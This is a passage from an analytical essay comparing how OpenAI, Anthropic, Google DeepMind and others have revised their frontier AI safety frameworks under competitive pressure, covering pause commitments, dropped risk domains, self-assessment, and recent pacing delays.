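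OpenAI added a clause of its own in April 2025. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its requirements in that domain on three conditions:

- It judges that the change will not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

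The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only partly does. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 90 out of 100 and a careless rival's rated 40, that condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 41. The first condition constrains OpenAI more, but it is also the hardest to check. If dangerous help is already easy to get elsewhere, almost any single model seems to add little risk, even though several companies reasoning this way could together make the situation much worse.

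Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, takes competitors' releases into account when judging risk. Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and needed evidence of a careless rival to lower them. For its most demanding measures, it now starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if evidence shows that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and that uncertainty now favours weaker safeguards.

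### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, were "rather negative" about version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubted that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect.

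They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option as the most honest, because relying on the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added.

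Other critics felt that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The escape clause is only a partial answer to them, because it was in a footnote and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. People who relied on the old promise now have reason to trust the new ones less.

Williams and Freund also identified promises that Anthropic could have made at little cost, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left these out, because a rival would gain little from a board vote at Anthropic. The company could also have moved its most expensive measures into the recommendations while adding these cheaper obligations.

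Their complaint about self-assessment also still has merit. Anthropic sets its goals, grades its progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report had significant redactions and covered a model that could dramatically accelerate research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has since gained the power to request a review, which is an improvement. But in July, Anthropic stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200 employees, saying that some information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. It had previously cited that wide internal readership as a check on excessive redaction, so the check is now somewhat weaker.

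Williams and Freund's criticism that Anthropic should push harder for regulation has held up less well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that goes well beyond the transparency laws now in force. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and controls on the pace of development.

### Weaker safeguards or fewer domains?

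Weakening a promise is different from narrowing the policy's scope, though critics often treat them as the same when discussing version 3.0. A developer can keep a domain but require less protection in it, or remove a domain whose protections cost almost nothing. Competition and cost should mainly affect promises that are expensive to keep and likely to apply soon. The table sorts some of the main changes on that basis; the cost judgements are estimates.

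| Change | Effect on the domain | Cost that the developer avoided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allows the release of High models with sufficient safeguards (2025) | Kept, with a looser promise | High: it could otherwise have had to withhold them |
| OpenAI drops persuasion (2025) | Removed | Uncertain: its models were one level below the release limit |
| Anthropic makes stronger security a recommendation (2026) | Kept, with a looser promise | High: possibly a long pause |
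| Anthropic drops nuclear and radiological weapons (2026) | Removed | Probably low |
| Anthropic drops its cyber assessment (2026) | No longer under study | Low: no safeguards depended on it |

Cost explains the weaker promises well. Anthropic loosened its requirements where it expected to reach a threshold soon and couldn't see how to meet the standard. Anthropic said in its announcement that it could have solved the problem by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

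Cost explains the removals much less well. Anthropic already needed ASL-3 protections for the same models because of biological weapons, and it had a nuclear classifier. Keeping nuclear weapons on the list would have meant some testing and paperwork, but probably no extra delay. The company also added sabotage in the same revision, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to shorten the list, although the addition required little because Anthropic mostly promised to publish information.

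OpenAI's removal of persuasion is the best candidate for a change driven by commercial pressure, because a High rating could have blocked a major release. Competition might therefore explain why OpenAI no longer wanted a binding threshold, but not why it removed the subject entirely, since making persuasion a Research Category would also have kept it from blocking a release.

Cost may also keep developers from formally adding a domain, as it may have kept Anthropic from adding cyber before 2026. It doesn't explain why cyber is missing from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, because that version attaches much lighter promises to its thresholds.

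### Did other developers follow Anthropic?

Other developers copied Anthropic's policy in the early years. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its first version. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic also says that some companies later built biological-weapons classifiers similar to its own.

In his November essay, Amodei describes how this can happen without any agreement between companies. Candidates often join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. No outsider has tested his account, but it is plausible when a few hundred researchers can choose between employers.

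thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two doubts. Candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. More seriously, a company that leads on safety by building the strongest models also encourages its rivals to build stronger models.

Williams and Freund feared that imitation could also weaken commitments, with other companies citing version 3.0 as an excuse to promise less without adopting anything like the Risk Reports. This cannot explain some of the best-known changes, because OpenAI relaxed its limit on releases and wrote its clause about rivals ten months before version 3.0. OpenAI might have taken the idea from Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but both companies faced the same competitive pressure and could have reached it separately.

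The revisions since version 3.0 show no clear trend toward weaker commitments. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security in several domains and introduced its lower Tracked Capability Levels, while Meta's second framework added loss of control. These changes are weak evidence against the fear that developers will promise less, because they concern scope and security more than promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or voided their promises to pause, but this doesn't show who influenced whom.

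In the clearest recent case of imitation, one developer followed another in making a safer commitment. Anthropic committed in September to giving embedded evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI made a similar commitment soon afterwards. But thezvi argues that neither has fully delivered, because that much access is expensive and exposes trade secrets. Competition thus seems to have encouraged both companies to make the commitment, but also limited how fully they kept it.

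### Did the calls to slow down produce stronger promises?

In September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He acknowledged that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The company had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

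The Straits Times reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety rather than an incident, and said Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also recently paused general releases of new frontier models.

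These steps count against the strongest version of the competition argument, that no leading company will slow down alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays costly. They came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when its valuation had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. His prediction still holds, but only narrowly, because six weeks may not be "significant" and the delay was voluntary. OpenAI's pauses in August are harder to reconcile with his prediction, since OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

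However, the waiting period also shows the effect of competition. Anthropic's wait is two weeks, between about a sixth and a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends the law require. Version 3.0 also sets a modest promise for Anthropic and a stricter one for the industry. A two-week wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, but it is probably too short to discover a subtle problem with the model.

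These steps had not become part of Anthropic's scaling policy either. Amodei described them as ones "we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can shorten the waiting period without revising the policy or consulting the Trust. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish in January 2027 a policy framework on the speed of AI research, but the framework appears to be about public policy rather than Anthropic's own obligations.

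OpenAI likewise framed its main proposal as rules for everyone. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also defends competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree on how to pace AI together. If they don't agree, a promise that depends on rivals' cooperation will require very little of OpenAI.
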